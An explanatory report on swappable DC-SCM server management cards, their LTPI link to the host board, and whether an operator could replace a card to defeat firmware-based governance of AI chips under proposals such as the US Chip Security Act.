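# Swappable DC-SCM management cards and the risk of an uncontrolled replacement

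## Server management controllers and their possible use in governing AI chips

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer inside a server that monitors, powers, updates and remotely controls it, independently of the main processor. Almost every data-centre server has one. Server makers traditionally soldered the BMC to the motherboard, but the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard moves it onto a card that a technician can replace. The standard comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs.

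Swappable management cards are convenient for companies that run servers, but they could also weaken the control of AI chips. Governments want to know where advanced chips are, and some proposals would restrict what their owners do with them. The firmware needed for this could run on a BMC, among other places. A company that wanted to evade the rules might replace the card with a compatible one that powers and cools the server as before but reports nothing.

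### What a BMC does

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and storage, and usually its own network port. It runs on standby power, so it works whenever the server is plugged in, even if the rest of the machine is off. It reads the temperature and voltage sensors, sets the fan speeds, switches the main power on and off, and logs faults. An administrator in another country can use it to open a remote console, which shows the server's screen and accepts keystrokes. They can also use it to install new firmware, the low-level software that a device runs from its own storage, including the firmware that starts the main processor.

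The operating system starts last, on a processor that the BMC can switch off and after firmware that the BMC can rewrite. Wiping the disks and reinstalling Linux does not change the BMC, and someone with full rights inside Linux may be unable to see what the BMC is doing. The BMC also has limited visibility, because its usual channels carry sensor readings and commands but not the data that an AI chip is processing.

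### Roots of trust, signed firmware and attestation

Whoever controls the BMC's firmware controls much of the server, so manufacturers have built checks on that firmware. When a manufacturer releases a new version, it runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short number that changes completely if a single byte changes. The manufacturer then signs that number with a private key, and firmware that carries such a signature is called signed firmware. The matching public key sits in the server's root of trust, the component that designers assume behaves correctly and that starts the checks on other firmware. At power-on, the root of trust hashes the stored file, uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, and lets the BMC start only if they match.

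Now suppose that version 6 had a security hole. It is still genuine, so its signature is valid, and unless the design also blocks old versions it will start. To find out which version a server is running, an outside party needs the hash itself, which engineers call a measurement. This party, the verifier, sends a fresh random number *n*. The root of trust answers with *n*, the measurement *h*, and a signature over both, made with a private key that belongs to that one device:

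reply = ( *n*, *h*, Sign<sub>device</sub>(*n* ‖ *h*) )

The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. It also checks that *n* is the number it has just sent, so that a recording of an old reply will not pass. Finally, it looks up *h* in a list of acceptable versions. Version 6 is not on the list, so the verifier rejects the server. This signed evidence of a device's identity and firmware is called attestation.

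The evidence covers only the device that holds the key. If someone removes that device, the verifier receives either no reply or a valid reply from the device in its new location.

### What governance firmware could do from a BMC

Governance firmware is firmware that reports on or restricts the use of AI chips on behalf of someone other than the operator. The operator is the party that owns or runs the server and has physical access to it. Governance firmware might have four functions, and a BMC suits some of them much better than others.

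The least demanding use of a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is to report an inventory. A BMC already collects the part and serial numbers of the components around it, and it could send the list to a regulator even while the server is off. But it can list only the parts in its own server, and anyone can copy a serial number. An AI chip can give stronger proof of its identity if its maker has put a private key inside it, as Nvidia does with its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips). The chip proves which chip it is by signing a fresh random number with that key. The BMC can pass the number in and the signature out, but it cannot make the signature itself.

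Reporting location relies on timing. A landmark server at a known place sends a challenge and measures the time *t* until a signed reply arrives. If signals travel at speed *v*, the device is no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after one millisecond means the device is within 100 km by fibre. The owner can add delay to make the device look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer than it is. Detours and waiting time in real networks also add delay. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not two neighbouring buildings.

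A BMC with a network port could answer these challenges, but the reply shows only the location of the device that holds the signing key. If that device is the BMC, the regulator learns where the BMC is, and the GPUs may be elsewhere. This hardly matters when the BMC is soldered into the same machine as the GPUs, but it is a significant problem when the BMC is on a removable card, which can be moved without them.

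A third function is enforcing a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which an AI chip performs operations only if it holds a valid cryptographic licence. A BMC already switches on a server's main power, so it could do something similar for the whole server by keeping that power off until it has checked a signed, dated permit. This would restrict only the server, so the same GPU would start normally in another server whose BMC did not require a permit. A check built into the GPU would still apply there.

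The last function is to limit power or performance. A BMC can read how many watts the server draws, cut its power supply and, on many servers, set a power cap for the GPUs. It cannot measure how much computation the server does with that power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, notes that Nvidia's H100 GPU already has internal counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would lead to false alarms. A power cap is also an imprecise limit on performance, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

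In all four cases the AI chip would be the better place for the function, but the chip-level versions are mostly not ready, while BMCs are already in server racks. Ansari classes on-chip metering of computation as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build, then four more years for enough of the new chips to spread.

### The owner as adversary

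Server security was designed to protect the server's owner. A bank that buys a server, for example, worries about malware hidden in firmware, a stolen administrator's password, or a supplier who slips in an altered part. Because the bank wants the security checks to work, it locks the server room, installs updates and calls the manufacturer when attestation fails. Designers can therefore give the owner useful freedoms, such as replacing a failed part or, on some machines, loading its own keys or turning off a check that is blocking a repair.

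Governance firmware has to withstand tampering by that same owner, who now has a reason to want the check to fail and also has the building, the tools and the spare parts. Unlike an intruder, who may get a few minutes at a rack, the owner has months, can buy a second server to practise on, and can accept the loss of a few boards. The owner also doesn't need to forge a signature if the component that checks signatures can be removed.

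O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of a 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, conclude that such mechanisms must withstand skilled and well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, which is a very high standard for a server part. Ansari separates adversaries into commercial firms, non-state groups and nation states, and argues for hardware that shows evidence of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. This seems a more realistic aim for a card designed to be removed, but it depends on someone looking for the evidence and on the operator having something to lose. A cloud company that needs new chips every year has much more to lose if an inspector finds the wrong card than a smuggler who has already broken the law.

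### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement for governance firmware is the US Chip Security Act, a bill against AI chip smuggling introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March 2026 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

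The committee's text requires advanced AI chips that leave the United States to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), quotes the committee's definition, which covers any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" and includes periodic on-site audits among its examples. The Department of Commerce would choose among the options and would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be surprise audits, so an operator could move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. An unapproved management card would be easy to move.

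The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists "legal attestations" among the possible mechanisms. These are statements by a company that its chips are all accounted for, and are unrelated to the cryptographic attestation described above. The estimated cost is $12 million through 2031, for the equivalent of ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

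In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Several details in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) bear on management cards:

- It covers computers as well as chips, so a mechanism elsewhere in the server could count.
- Nothing in it directs Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".
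- Within two years Commerce would have to estimate what it would cost to tamper with or circumvent such mechanisms at scale. If the mechanism ran on a card, the price of a substitute card would belong in that estimate.
- Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks and signs of tampering. In the committee's wording the rule "includes" that duty.
- It does not apply to chips inside the United States.

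Of the four functions, the bill covers inventory and location but not licences or power limits. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting an earlier text, states that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June wording is weaker, saying only that the section does not direct Commerce to require them. Some legislators do want a licence requirement. Before the Act existed, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting. Foster, now a cosponsor of the Act, intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

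Industry and sponsors disagree about whether the mechanisms can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that they could do it. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on one side's memory of a conversation. Nvidia's later conduct at least partly supports Foster. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the company announced on 30 November that neoclouds (newer cloud firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The software covers more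 than 100,000 GPUs and judges location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Tracking is evidently feasible for customers who install the software, but Foster's account does not settle whether it would work against an owner who tries to defeat it.

The bill would become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that senators were set to add the bill and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was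 the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December the final text had not been released but was expected within days, so the wording above may change.

### Whether anyone proposes to use the BMC

The June text mentions neither a BMC nor the DC-SCM standard. The technical proposals closest to it place their controls in or beside the AI chip. Ansari describes three designs for metering computation: thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, a guard processor in the same sealed enclosure, and the chip's existing counters. O'Gara and colleagues also put the licence check in the chip. Someone may have published a design that gives these jobs to a BMC, but the scenario in which an operator swaps out a card carrying governance firmware is an inference from server architecture and does not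 rest on such a design.

The inference is reasonable because a BMC has its own network connection and controls the server's power. Adding a function to it would need new firmware but no new silicon, which suits a bill that avoids requiring hardware changes for location checks. However, software on the main processor or firmware inside the GPU would also fit the legal definition, and Nvidia has started with software that its customers install.

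## What the DC-SCM standard moves onto a card

The DC-SCM standard divides the server motherboard into two boards. The host board, or Host Processor Module (HPM), keeps the main processors and memory. The management card carries the BMC and usually the root of trust. A standard connector, the DC-SCI, joins the two boards.

### Why the industry split the motherboard

One reason for moving the BMC to a card is the price of circuit boards, which rises with the board's area, the number of copper layers and the quality of the insulation between them. New processors need expensive boards because their links to memory and expansion cards are so fast that ordinary insulation would weaken the signals too much. A BMC gains nothing from such a board because its own link is slower. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) gives the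 speeds as 32 billion transfers per second for the processor's links to expansion cards and 5 billion for the BMC chip's link. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers for other companies' websites, needed at least 14 layers for its new host board. The BMC and the parts around it fit on a board of 8 or 10 layers with cheaper insulation, so moving them to a card makes the expensive board smaller.

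Server companies can also replace the card and the host board at different times. They can keep the old card when they adopt new processors, or change the card to improve security without redesigning the host board. Cloudflare worked on its card with the server maker Lenovo, and the resulting specification, *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023), lists the use of one card across several generations of host board as one of its aims.

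Firmware is a third reason. Cloudflare used to maintain a separate BMC firmware image for each server model. Its cards now run a single image based on OpenBMC, an open-source Linux system for BMCs. The image contains a hardware description for each supported model, and the card loads the right one after reading the host board's product information. A security fix then reaches every model in one release. A regulator might also like having only one image to add governance firmware to. But the firmware on an ordinary card can therefore already adapt to many host boards, which would help anyone who wanted to fit a different card.

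Finally, a standard connector lets a buyer get the card from one company and the host board from another. Before the split, a customer with unusual security requirements needed a special motherboard. Now the special parts can go on the card, and every customer can use the same host board.

### The revisions

The idea reached the Open Compute Project by 15 March 2019, the date of a "First Look" document in the project's *Server/Archive*. Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the early adopters, according to Electronic Design.

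Revision 1.0 defined the basic division between card and host board. Revision 2.0, dated 27 July 2022, changed how the two exchange slow control signals. According to Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP User Guide* (2025), that revision introduced LTPI, a serial link that carries many such signals at once, to replace two simpler serial links.

Revision 2.1 was a smaller change. Open Compute Project's *DC-MHS 03-15-23* (2023), a set of meeting slides, lists two new vertical card shapes, corrections, and extra uses for some pins, most of them for host boards that hold two independent servers. It seems to be the latest revision in commercial use. Lattice Semiconductor's *Lattice OCP Ready Solutions for DC-SCM and HPM CPLD Connectivity*, a product page with documents from as late as June 2026, cites revisions 2.0 and 2.1 only. (The "2.2" on that page is the version number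 of a user guide.)

### The parts of Project Argus

Cloudflare and Lenovo's card is a good example because they published nearly everything about it, including the circuit diagrams and component list. It follows revision 2.0 of the DC-SCM standard and draws less than 20 watts.

The BMC is an AST2600, a chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, with 1 GB of working memory and 128 MB of flash storage for its firmware. The card has a dedicated network socket for the BMC, a display connector, USB sockets and a power button, so an administrator who plugs a screen into the server is plugging it into the management card.

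A second ASPEED chip, the AST1060, is the root of trust. It checks the BMC's firmware and the firmware that starts the main processor, and if the main copy of either fails, it tries a backup. While the server runs, the AST1060 also monitors some of the connections between chips and can block commands on them. The manufacturer writes the public keys that these checks rely on into memory that can be written only once, so whoever orders the card from the factory can decide whose firmware it will accept without involving the maker of the host board.

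The third main chip is a Lattice MachXO3D, a small programmable logic chip. It collects signals from buttons, lights and other components and exchanges them with a similar chip on the host board over LTPI. Nguyen and colleagues note that the AST1060 does not check the logic chip's configuration, because the MachXO3D has its own secure start-up. A signed report that covered only what the AST1060 checks would therefore omit a chip that handles some of the server's power and reset signals.

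The card also holds a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records what a computer booted. In Argus, the TPM is on a small removable module with a tamper-proof screw. Someone replacing the card could fit a new TPM or, with the right tool, move the old one to the new card. This choice matters if a verifier identifies the server by a key in the TPM, because the key moves with the module.

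The card's flash memory holds both the main processor's boot firmware and the BMC's firmware. At start-up, the processor reads its first instructions from the card through the connector. A replacement card therefore needs boot firmware that matches the host board and working BMC firmware. For a card from an unrelated supplier, this is probably a bigger obstacle than the connector, although an operator that already owns the server could have a legitimate copy of the firmware.

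Nguyen and colleagues leave a good deal on the host board:

- the processors, the memory and the circuits that power them
- a logic chip that switches on the host board's power supplies in the right order
- a small memory chip with the board's identification data, known as its FRU record
- the clock battery
- optionally, a switch that registers when someone opens the server's lid
- a protective circuit that can cut off power to the card

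AI chips also stay on the host side, whether they plug into the host board or sit on their own boards. Swapping the card replaces the BMC, the root of trust and the stored boot firmware all at once, but does not change the AI chips or any keys inside them.

Two screws fasten the card to the connector, and Argus adds an internal lock. The design does not support inserting or removing a card while the server has power, so a technician has to shut it down first. Lenovo's *Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) replacement*, part of the manual for its HS350X V3 server, treats replacing the card as ordinary maintenance.

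### What crosses the connector

The DC-SCI has 168 contacts, 84 on each side of the card's edge. *DC-SCI Pin Definition*, the working file in which engineers negotiated the layout for revision 2.0, gives the ground contacts extra length so that they touch before the power contacts do. The signals in the Argus version fall into these groups:

| Signals | Use |
|---|---|
| 12-volt standby power | Feeds the card from the host board, even when the main processor is off |
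| Presence and sequencing | Let the two boards detect each other and switch on in the right order |
| Power for the identity chip | Lets the card read the host board's FRU record before the rest of that board has power |
| LTPI | Combines many slow control signals in one serial link |
| SGPIO | A simpler serial link for status and control signals, which Argus keeps beside LTPI |
| I2C and I3C | Connect the BMC to sensors, power supplies, voltage regulators, drive bays and memory modules |
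| eSPI | Carries messages between the main processor and the BMC |
| QSPI | Gives the main processor access to its boot firmware on the card |
| TPM SPI | Gives the main processor a separate path to the TPM, on servers that need one |
| Card-controlled SPI | Gives the card access to devices on the host board, such as its logic chip |
| PCIe | Provides a faster link between the BMC and the main processor, with spare lanes for other devices |
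| USB 2.0 | Connects the main processor to the BMC and to a socket on the front of the card |
| NC-SI | Lets the BMC share a network adapter on the host board's side |
| UART | Carries text consoles for the main processor and the host board's logic chip |
| JTAG | Lets the BMC program logic chips on the host board and debug its processors |
| PECI | Lets the BMC monitor the health of the processors |
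| Intrusion switch, clock battery and power button | Pass the lid switch's state, battery power and button presses to the card |

Several of these interfaces give the card considerable power over the host board. Through JTAG, for instance, the BMC can load a new configuration into the host board's logic chip, one of the few components there that might have checked the card. NC-SI gives the BMC a second route to the network, so governance firmware that reports to an outside party may still be able to report after someone unplugs the cable from the card's own socket.

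The BMC's links are far too slow to carry the data that AI chips exchange. The AST2600's single PCIe lane runs at 5 billion transfers per second and carries about half a gigabyte each second. Nvidia's *Hardware*, the documentation for its DGX GB200 rack, lists a capacity of 57.6 terabits per second for traffic between GPUs through a single switch tray, more than 10,000 times as much.

### What the standard leaves to the maker

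The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Management* describes the card as a module "specified by its connector pin-out", which may come in more than one shape. The standard gives dimensions for each permitted shape, assigns functions to the pins, and sets the order in which the card and host board power up. It also defines the format of the record that the card reads to identify the type of host board.

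The standard lets the card's maker choose the BMC chip, the root of trust, the firmware, the keys, the front panel and the lock. A card without governance firmware could therefore comply fully with the standard, as could a card whose root of trust accepts only its owner's firmware. Cloudflare wanted cards that would work across server suppliers, so it published its own choices on most of these open points.

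The same freedom makes compatibility less certain. Many pins have alternative functions, partly because large companies asked for them while the layout was under discussion. The change log in *DC-SCI Pin Definition* records a USB option for HPE, a change for IBM to servers with two nodes, and a USB arrangement, described as "very atypical", for one unnamed company. One pair of pins can carry PCIe data, a second LTPI link or a video signal, so a card and a host board can both follow the standard but use that pair for different purposes. Compatibility also depends on the connector. According to slides from the Open Compute Project, one newer variant that joins several ground contacts together does not work in DC-SCM slots.

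The industry has been trying to remove these differences. By March 2023 the Open Compute Project had started work on a common host-board design, called Type 1, to make hardware interchangeable across processor brands. *OCP DC-SCM r2p1 v1p1 RC2-based HCC Type 1 Ver1p0*, an April 2024 pin list that someone reposted on a document-sharing site, allows at most one function for each pin and drops support for two-node host boards. If the list is accurate, a card and a server from different suppliers are much more likely to work together when both are Type 1 than when both merely comply with revision 2.0.

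Host boards are also becoming more uniform. The related Data Center Modular Hardware System project standardises their sizes, power connections and links to other parts. Open Compute Project's *Server/MHS* lists engineers from Dell, HPE, Intel and AMD among its authors, and an October 2023 talk on the "road" to interchangeable host boards. As the boards become more interchangeable, repairs get easier and an operator could try more cards in a given server.

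### Cards and servers on the market

Several companies sell the cards as separate products. Flex (2025), a contract manufacturer, offers the SCM202A for revision 2.0 and the SCM202B for revision 2.1 with the Type 1 pin layout. Both use the same ASPEED BMC and root-of-trust chips as Argus, and Flex advertises them for any server with a matching DC-SCI. The Open Compute Project's *PEGATRON OCP DC-SCM 2.0* lists a card from the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron that also has an AST2600, with an optional TPM.

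Axiado, a US chip company, instead uses a control chip of its own design in its SCM3000 cards, according to Joosting's *OCP-compliant data center security modules*. *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a board design that Axiado has published. An inspector therefore could not assume that every legitimate card contains the same chips, although the AST2600 is evidently a common choice.

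Among large server makers, Dell uses DC-SCM cards in servers with iDRAC10, its own management controller, and HPE uses them in its Gen12 range. That range includes the DL380a, a GPU server, so the standard has already reached the kind of machine that export controls are meant to track. But Dell and HPE both put their own firmware and security on the card, so a Flex card that fits the slot would not necessarily start one of their servers.

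### Nvidia's rack systems

The position is less clear for Nvidia's rack systems, which contain much of the most powerful AI hardware. A DGX GB200 rack has 18 compute trays, each with two main processors and four GPUs. Nvidia's documentation describes a "BMC module" with its own network socket in every tray. The equivalent tray in the newer GB300 system has "one BMC card for system management", according to Lenovo Press. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, lists a BMC among the management modules of the next generation, Vera Rubin.

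These modules do the same job as a DC-SCM card, but none of the three sources identifies them as one. Nvidia announced in 2024 that it had contributed the GB200 rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project. Norton (2025), an Nvidia engineer, says in the presentation *Case Study* that the designs are based on Open Compute specifications, but does not name DC-SCM. Whether the modules are DC-SCM cards may also vary between manufacturers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300* reports that customers can adapt the management and network parts of Nvidia's design. An operator could presumably remove the BMC module from any of these trays, but would have fewer alternative suppliers if the connector is not the standard one.

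The racks also contain many more BMCs than a simple server does. A rack of 72 GPUs has 63: one in each of the 18 compute trays, 36 on the BlueField-3 network processors (two per compute tray), and one in each of the nine switch trays. A rule that required governance firmware "on the BMC" would have to specify which one.

Nvidia also uses a separate controller, the Host Management Controller (HMC), for the accelerator boards. According to its documentation, the BMC and HMC manage the tray's hardware together, with outside access through the BMC and console interfaces. The April 2026 release notes for the GB300 system (Nvidia, 2026) still list the two as separate components.

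Governance firmware on the HMC would stay in the tray if an operator replaced only the BMC module. Its reports would probably have to pass through the BMC, which could block them but, if the HMC signed them with its own key, could not forge them. The HMC can also be removable. In a server with Nvidia's four-GPU GB200 NVL4 board, it is a separate card, and Lenovo publishes instructions for replacing it.

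## How LTPI connects the card to the host board

Many of the signals between a management card and its host board are single bits, such as "reset the processor" or "the power supply is ready". Giving each one its own wire would use up much of the connector. For the Project Argus card, Nguyen and colleagues list 25 of these signals that instead travel over LTPI, a serial link that needs only eight contacts.

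The first version of the DC-SCM standard used two serial GPIO (general-purpose input/output) links for this job. A GPIO signal is a wire that is either on or off. A serial GPIO link reads a row of such wires, sends their states one after another, and sets a matching row of wires at the far end. Lattice Semiconductor's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface Reference Design* mentions "shortcomings" of the older links without listing them. According to Intel, LTPI has more bandwidth and is easier to extend. It can also carry whole I2C buses for sensors and the UART lines for text consoles. The change probably needed no extra contacts. The one serial GPIO link that Argus keeps uses four wires, so two would need eight, the same as LTPI.

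### The wires and the logic chips

LTPI uses low-voltage differential signalling (LVDS), in which two wires carry opposite versions of the same signal. The receiver reads the difference between them, so interference that affects both wires equally cancels out. LTPI uses four pairs of wires. Two pairs run from the card to the host board, one carrying data and the other carrying the clock that marks when to read each bit. The other two pairs do the same in the opposite direction, so both boards can send at once.

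The programmable logic chip at each end combines separate signals to send over the link and separates those that arrive. A designer sets the chip's circuits by loading a configuration file. The two chips can come from different companies. Argus has a Lattice chip on the card, while Kondapalli and colleagues use an AMD chip for Axiado's Tahoe card. Chip makers such as Intel, Lattice and Microchip also supply ready-made LTPI designs for their own products. Microchip's is called *CoreLTPI*. The Open Compute Project publishes another design as open-source code, so a company building a card does not have to implement the protocol itself.

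One card can also serve two host boards, which Lattice Semiconductor's *DC-SCM LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface* supports. Replacing that card would then change the management of both boards.

### Starting the link

Everything on the link travels in 16-byte frames. According to Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface IP User Guide* (2025), each frame contains a start symbol, a byte for the frame type, 13 bytes of content and a one-byte checksum. The sending chip uses standard 8b/10b encoding to convert each 8-bit byte into 10 bits, so a frame is 160 bits long on the wire. The extra bits make the signal change often enough for reliable reception and leave some patterns free to serve as start symbols.

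The start-up sequence in Lattice Semiconductor's *DC-SCM LTPI IP Core* (2022) has six main stages:

1. Link detect. Both chips begin at 25 MHz with one bit per clock cycle, a speed that every LTPI device must support. Each repeatedly sends a frame with its LTPI version and the speeds it can use. A chip first has to find where the frames begin and receive three with correct checksums. It moves on when it has then received at least seven in a row and sent at least 255, or as soon as it receives a frame from the next stage.
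2. Link speed. Each chip picks the fastest speed that both support and sends it to the other. If the card supports 200, 100 and 25 MHz and the host board supports 100 and 25 MHz, they choose 100 MHz. If the two have not agreed after 255 frames, they go back to link detect.
3. Advertise. The chips switch to the chosen speed and exchange lists of features, such as the number of GPIO signals, which I2C buses are available and how fast the UART lines can run. This takes at least a millisecond, to let the link settle. Three lost frames in a row restart the whole sequence.
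4. Configure. The card sends the list of features it wants to use.
5. Accept. The host board replies with the features that are both on the card's list and on its own. Suppose the card requests six I2C buses (111111) and the host board has only the first four (001111). The reply is 001111. Because this differs from the request, the card returns to the advertise stage after 32 frames and can then ask for less.
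6. Operation. Once the request and the reply match, the card starts sending ordinary traffic. The host board also returns to the advertise stage if this traffic does not begin within 15 frames. After that, three lost frames in a row restart the sequence.

Every failure in this sequence leads to another attempt, and the host board does not permanently reject a card at any stage. Lattice's design raises an error signal when the link fails or a stage times out, but leaves the response to whoever designs the rest of the board. That designer could use the signal to keep the server off, but this would stop only cards that cannot complete the start-up sequence.

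### What the frames carry

In operation, the link sends an unbroken stream of frames in each direction. Most are input/output frames, which carry the current state of the GPIO, UART and I2C signals. The standard layout is as follows, with bytes numbered from zero:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Start symbol and frame type |
| 2 | Counter for the normal-latency GPIO signals |
| 3–4 | 16 low-latency GPIO signals |
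| 5–6 | 16 normal-latency GPIO signals |
| 7 | Two UART lines, four bits each |
| 8–10 | Six I2C buses, four bits each |
| 11–14 | 32 bits for the maker's own use |
| 15 | Checksum |

Every frame carries all 16 low-latency GPIO signals, which are the urgent ones. Each frame also carries one group of up to 16 normal-latency signals, so a full update of *N* normal-latency signals takes *N*/16 frames, rounded up. The counter in byte 2 shows which group a frame contains. Intel allows up to 1,024 normal-latency signals, which would take 64 frames to update.

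For each UART line, the chip reads the wire three times per frame and sends the three readings, plus one bit for flow control. The chip at the other end reproduces the pattern of highs and lows without having to interpret the text.

I2C is harder to carry because the device at one end has to wait for an answer from the other. The logic chip turns each event on the bus (a start, a stop, a 0 or a 1) into a four-bit code. It then pauses the bus by holding the clock wire low, which I2C permits, until the far end confirms that it has reproduced the event. The only effect on the devices is that the bus runs more slowly.

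The second type of operational frame, the data frame, reads or writes a memory address on the host board. It contains a command, a four-byte address and up to four bytes of data. It also carries the low-latency signals so that those signals are not delayed. The chips send data frames only when needed, between input/output frames. In Lattice's design, the BMC always makes the request and the host board responds, so the host board cannot use this channel to request data from the card.

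### Following one signal

The time to send a frame depends on its length and the speed of the link. If the clock runs at frequency *f* and the link sends *b* bits per clock cycle, then

*T* = (16 × 10) / (*f* × *b*)

A 160-bit frame takes 6.4 microseconds to send at the starting speed of 25 MHz and one bit per cycle. At two bits per cycle, it takes 0.8 microseconds at 100 MHz and 0.2 microseconds at 400 MHz, the fastest setting in Lattice's 2022 design.

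Suppose an Argus card and its host board have negotiated 100 MHz with two bits per cycle, and an administrator tells the BMC to reset the server. The BMC's equivalent of the reset button is one of the low-latency signals in Argus. It is at position 12, counting from zero, and is active when the wire is low.

The BMC pulls the reset wire low. The card's logic chip reads its inputs once per frame, so it may take up to 0.8 microseconds to register the change. It then puts a 0 in position 12 of the next frame, which takes another 0.8 microseconds to send. The chip on the host board can't use the frame until it receives the checksum at the end. If the checksum is correct, the host's chip pulls its own reset wire low, at most 1.6 microseconds after the BMC did, plus a small processing delay in each chip. If interference has damaged the frame, the host's chip discards it and leaves the wire as it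 was. The next frame arrives 0.8 microseconds later with the same 0.

The BMC's power-button signal is a normal-latency signal in position 17 of 24. The standard layout needs two frames to carry 24 signals, so the worst-case delay is 2.4 microseconds, which is too short to matter for a power button.

Start-up is also quick. Sending 255 link-detect frames takes about 1.6 milliseconds, and the advertise stage takes at least another millisecond. A new card could therefore have a working link in about three milliseconds, not counting the time needed to change clock speeds.

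### Why a working link does not identify the card

The start-up sequence shows that the device at the other end follows the LTPI protocol and has compatible features. Any card with a suitable LTPI design can pass it, which the standard is meant to allow. Kondapalli and colleagues say that Tahoe requires only that a host board comply with DC-SCM.

Passing the sequence does not guarantee that the server will work, because the frames contain only positions and values. If a card sends its reset signal in position 12 and the host board reads it from position 9, both chips will report a healthy link, but the reset button will do something else or nothing. Antmicro, an engineering company that publishes open hardware designs, demonstrated a card controlling an Intel host board, with a different model of Lattice chip on each. Software on the card read the board's temperature sensors and set the fan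 speeds through LTPI. But Antmicro had written new configurations for both chips, so the demonstration does not show that an unmodified host board would work with an unfamiliar card. Antmicro also describes a workaround in which the card reads a description of the host board from its FRU record and rearranges its own signals to match.

The closest thing to an identity in the LTPI frames is a 16-bit platform number that each side sends during the advertise stage. The designer sets this number when generating the configuration, and every card of the same model can share it. Lattice's conditions for leaving the advertise stage do not include checking the number. A host board could be designed to reject unexpected numbers, but this would catch mistakes rather than deliberate substitution, because the number crosses the link unencrypted and anyone can copy it.

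The checksum, an eight-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), does not identify the sender either. The sending chip treats the frame, apart from the start symbol, as a long binary polynomial, divides it by *x*<sup>8</sup> + *x*<sup>2</sup> + *x* + 1, and sends the remainder. The receiving chip repeats the division and compares the results. A badly scrambled frame has only about a 1 in 256 chance of passing. But the calculation involves no secret, so a frame from an uncontrolled card will also have a correct checksum. Identifying the sender would require a calculation that includes a secret key an impostor does not have. Lattice lets designers choose a different polynomial, which would prevent an ordinary card from communicating. But every approved card for that server would need the same polynomial, and it would not distinguish an approved card from a copy.

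The start-up sequence and frame layouts in Lattice's guide include no key, signature or encryption. Intel's guide says that the card ensures signals travel "securely and efficiently", but the link-management functions it lists are start-up, building and reading frames, checksums and 8b/10b encoding, none of which is cryptographic. Intel's configuration settings also have no place to enter a key. The change log of Open Compute Project's *DC-SCM LTPI Reference Implementation* (2023) runs to January 2026 and covers revision 1.2 of the LTPI specification. Lattice associates that revision with DC-SCM 2.2, which is newer than 2.1. The changes for revision 1.2 concern errors, timeouts and lost links, and the log has no entry about authentication.

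These sources describe implementations, not the specification itself. However, if the specification required authentication, a design without it could not connect to other compliant products. The specification could still include an optional security feature.

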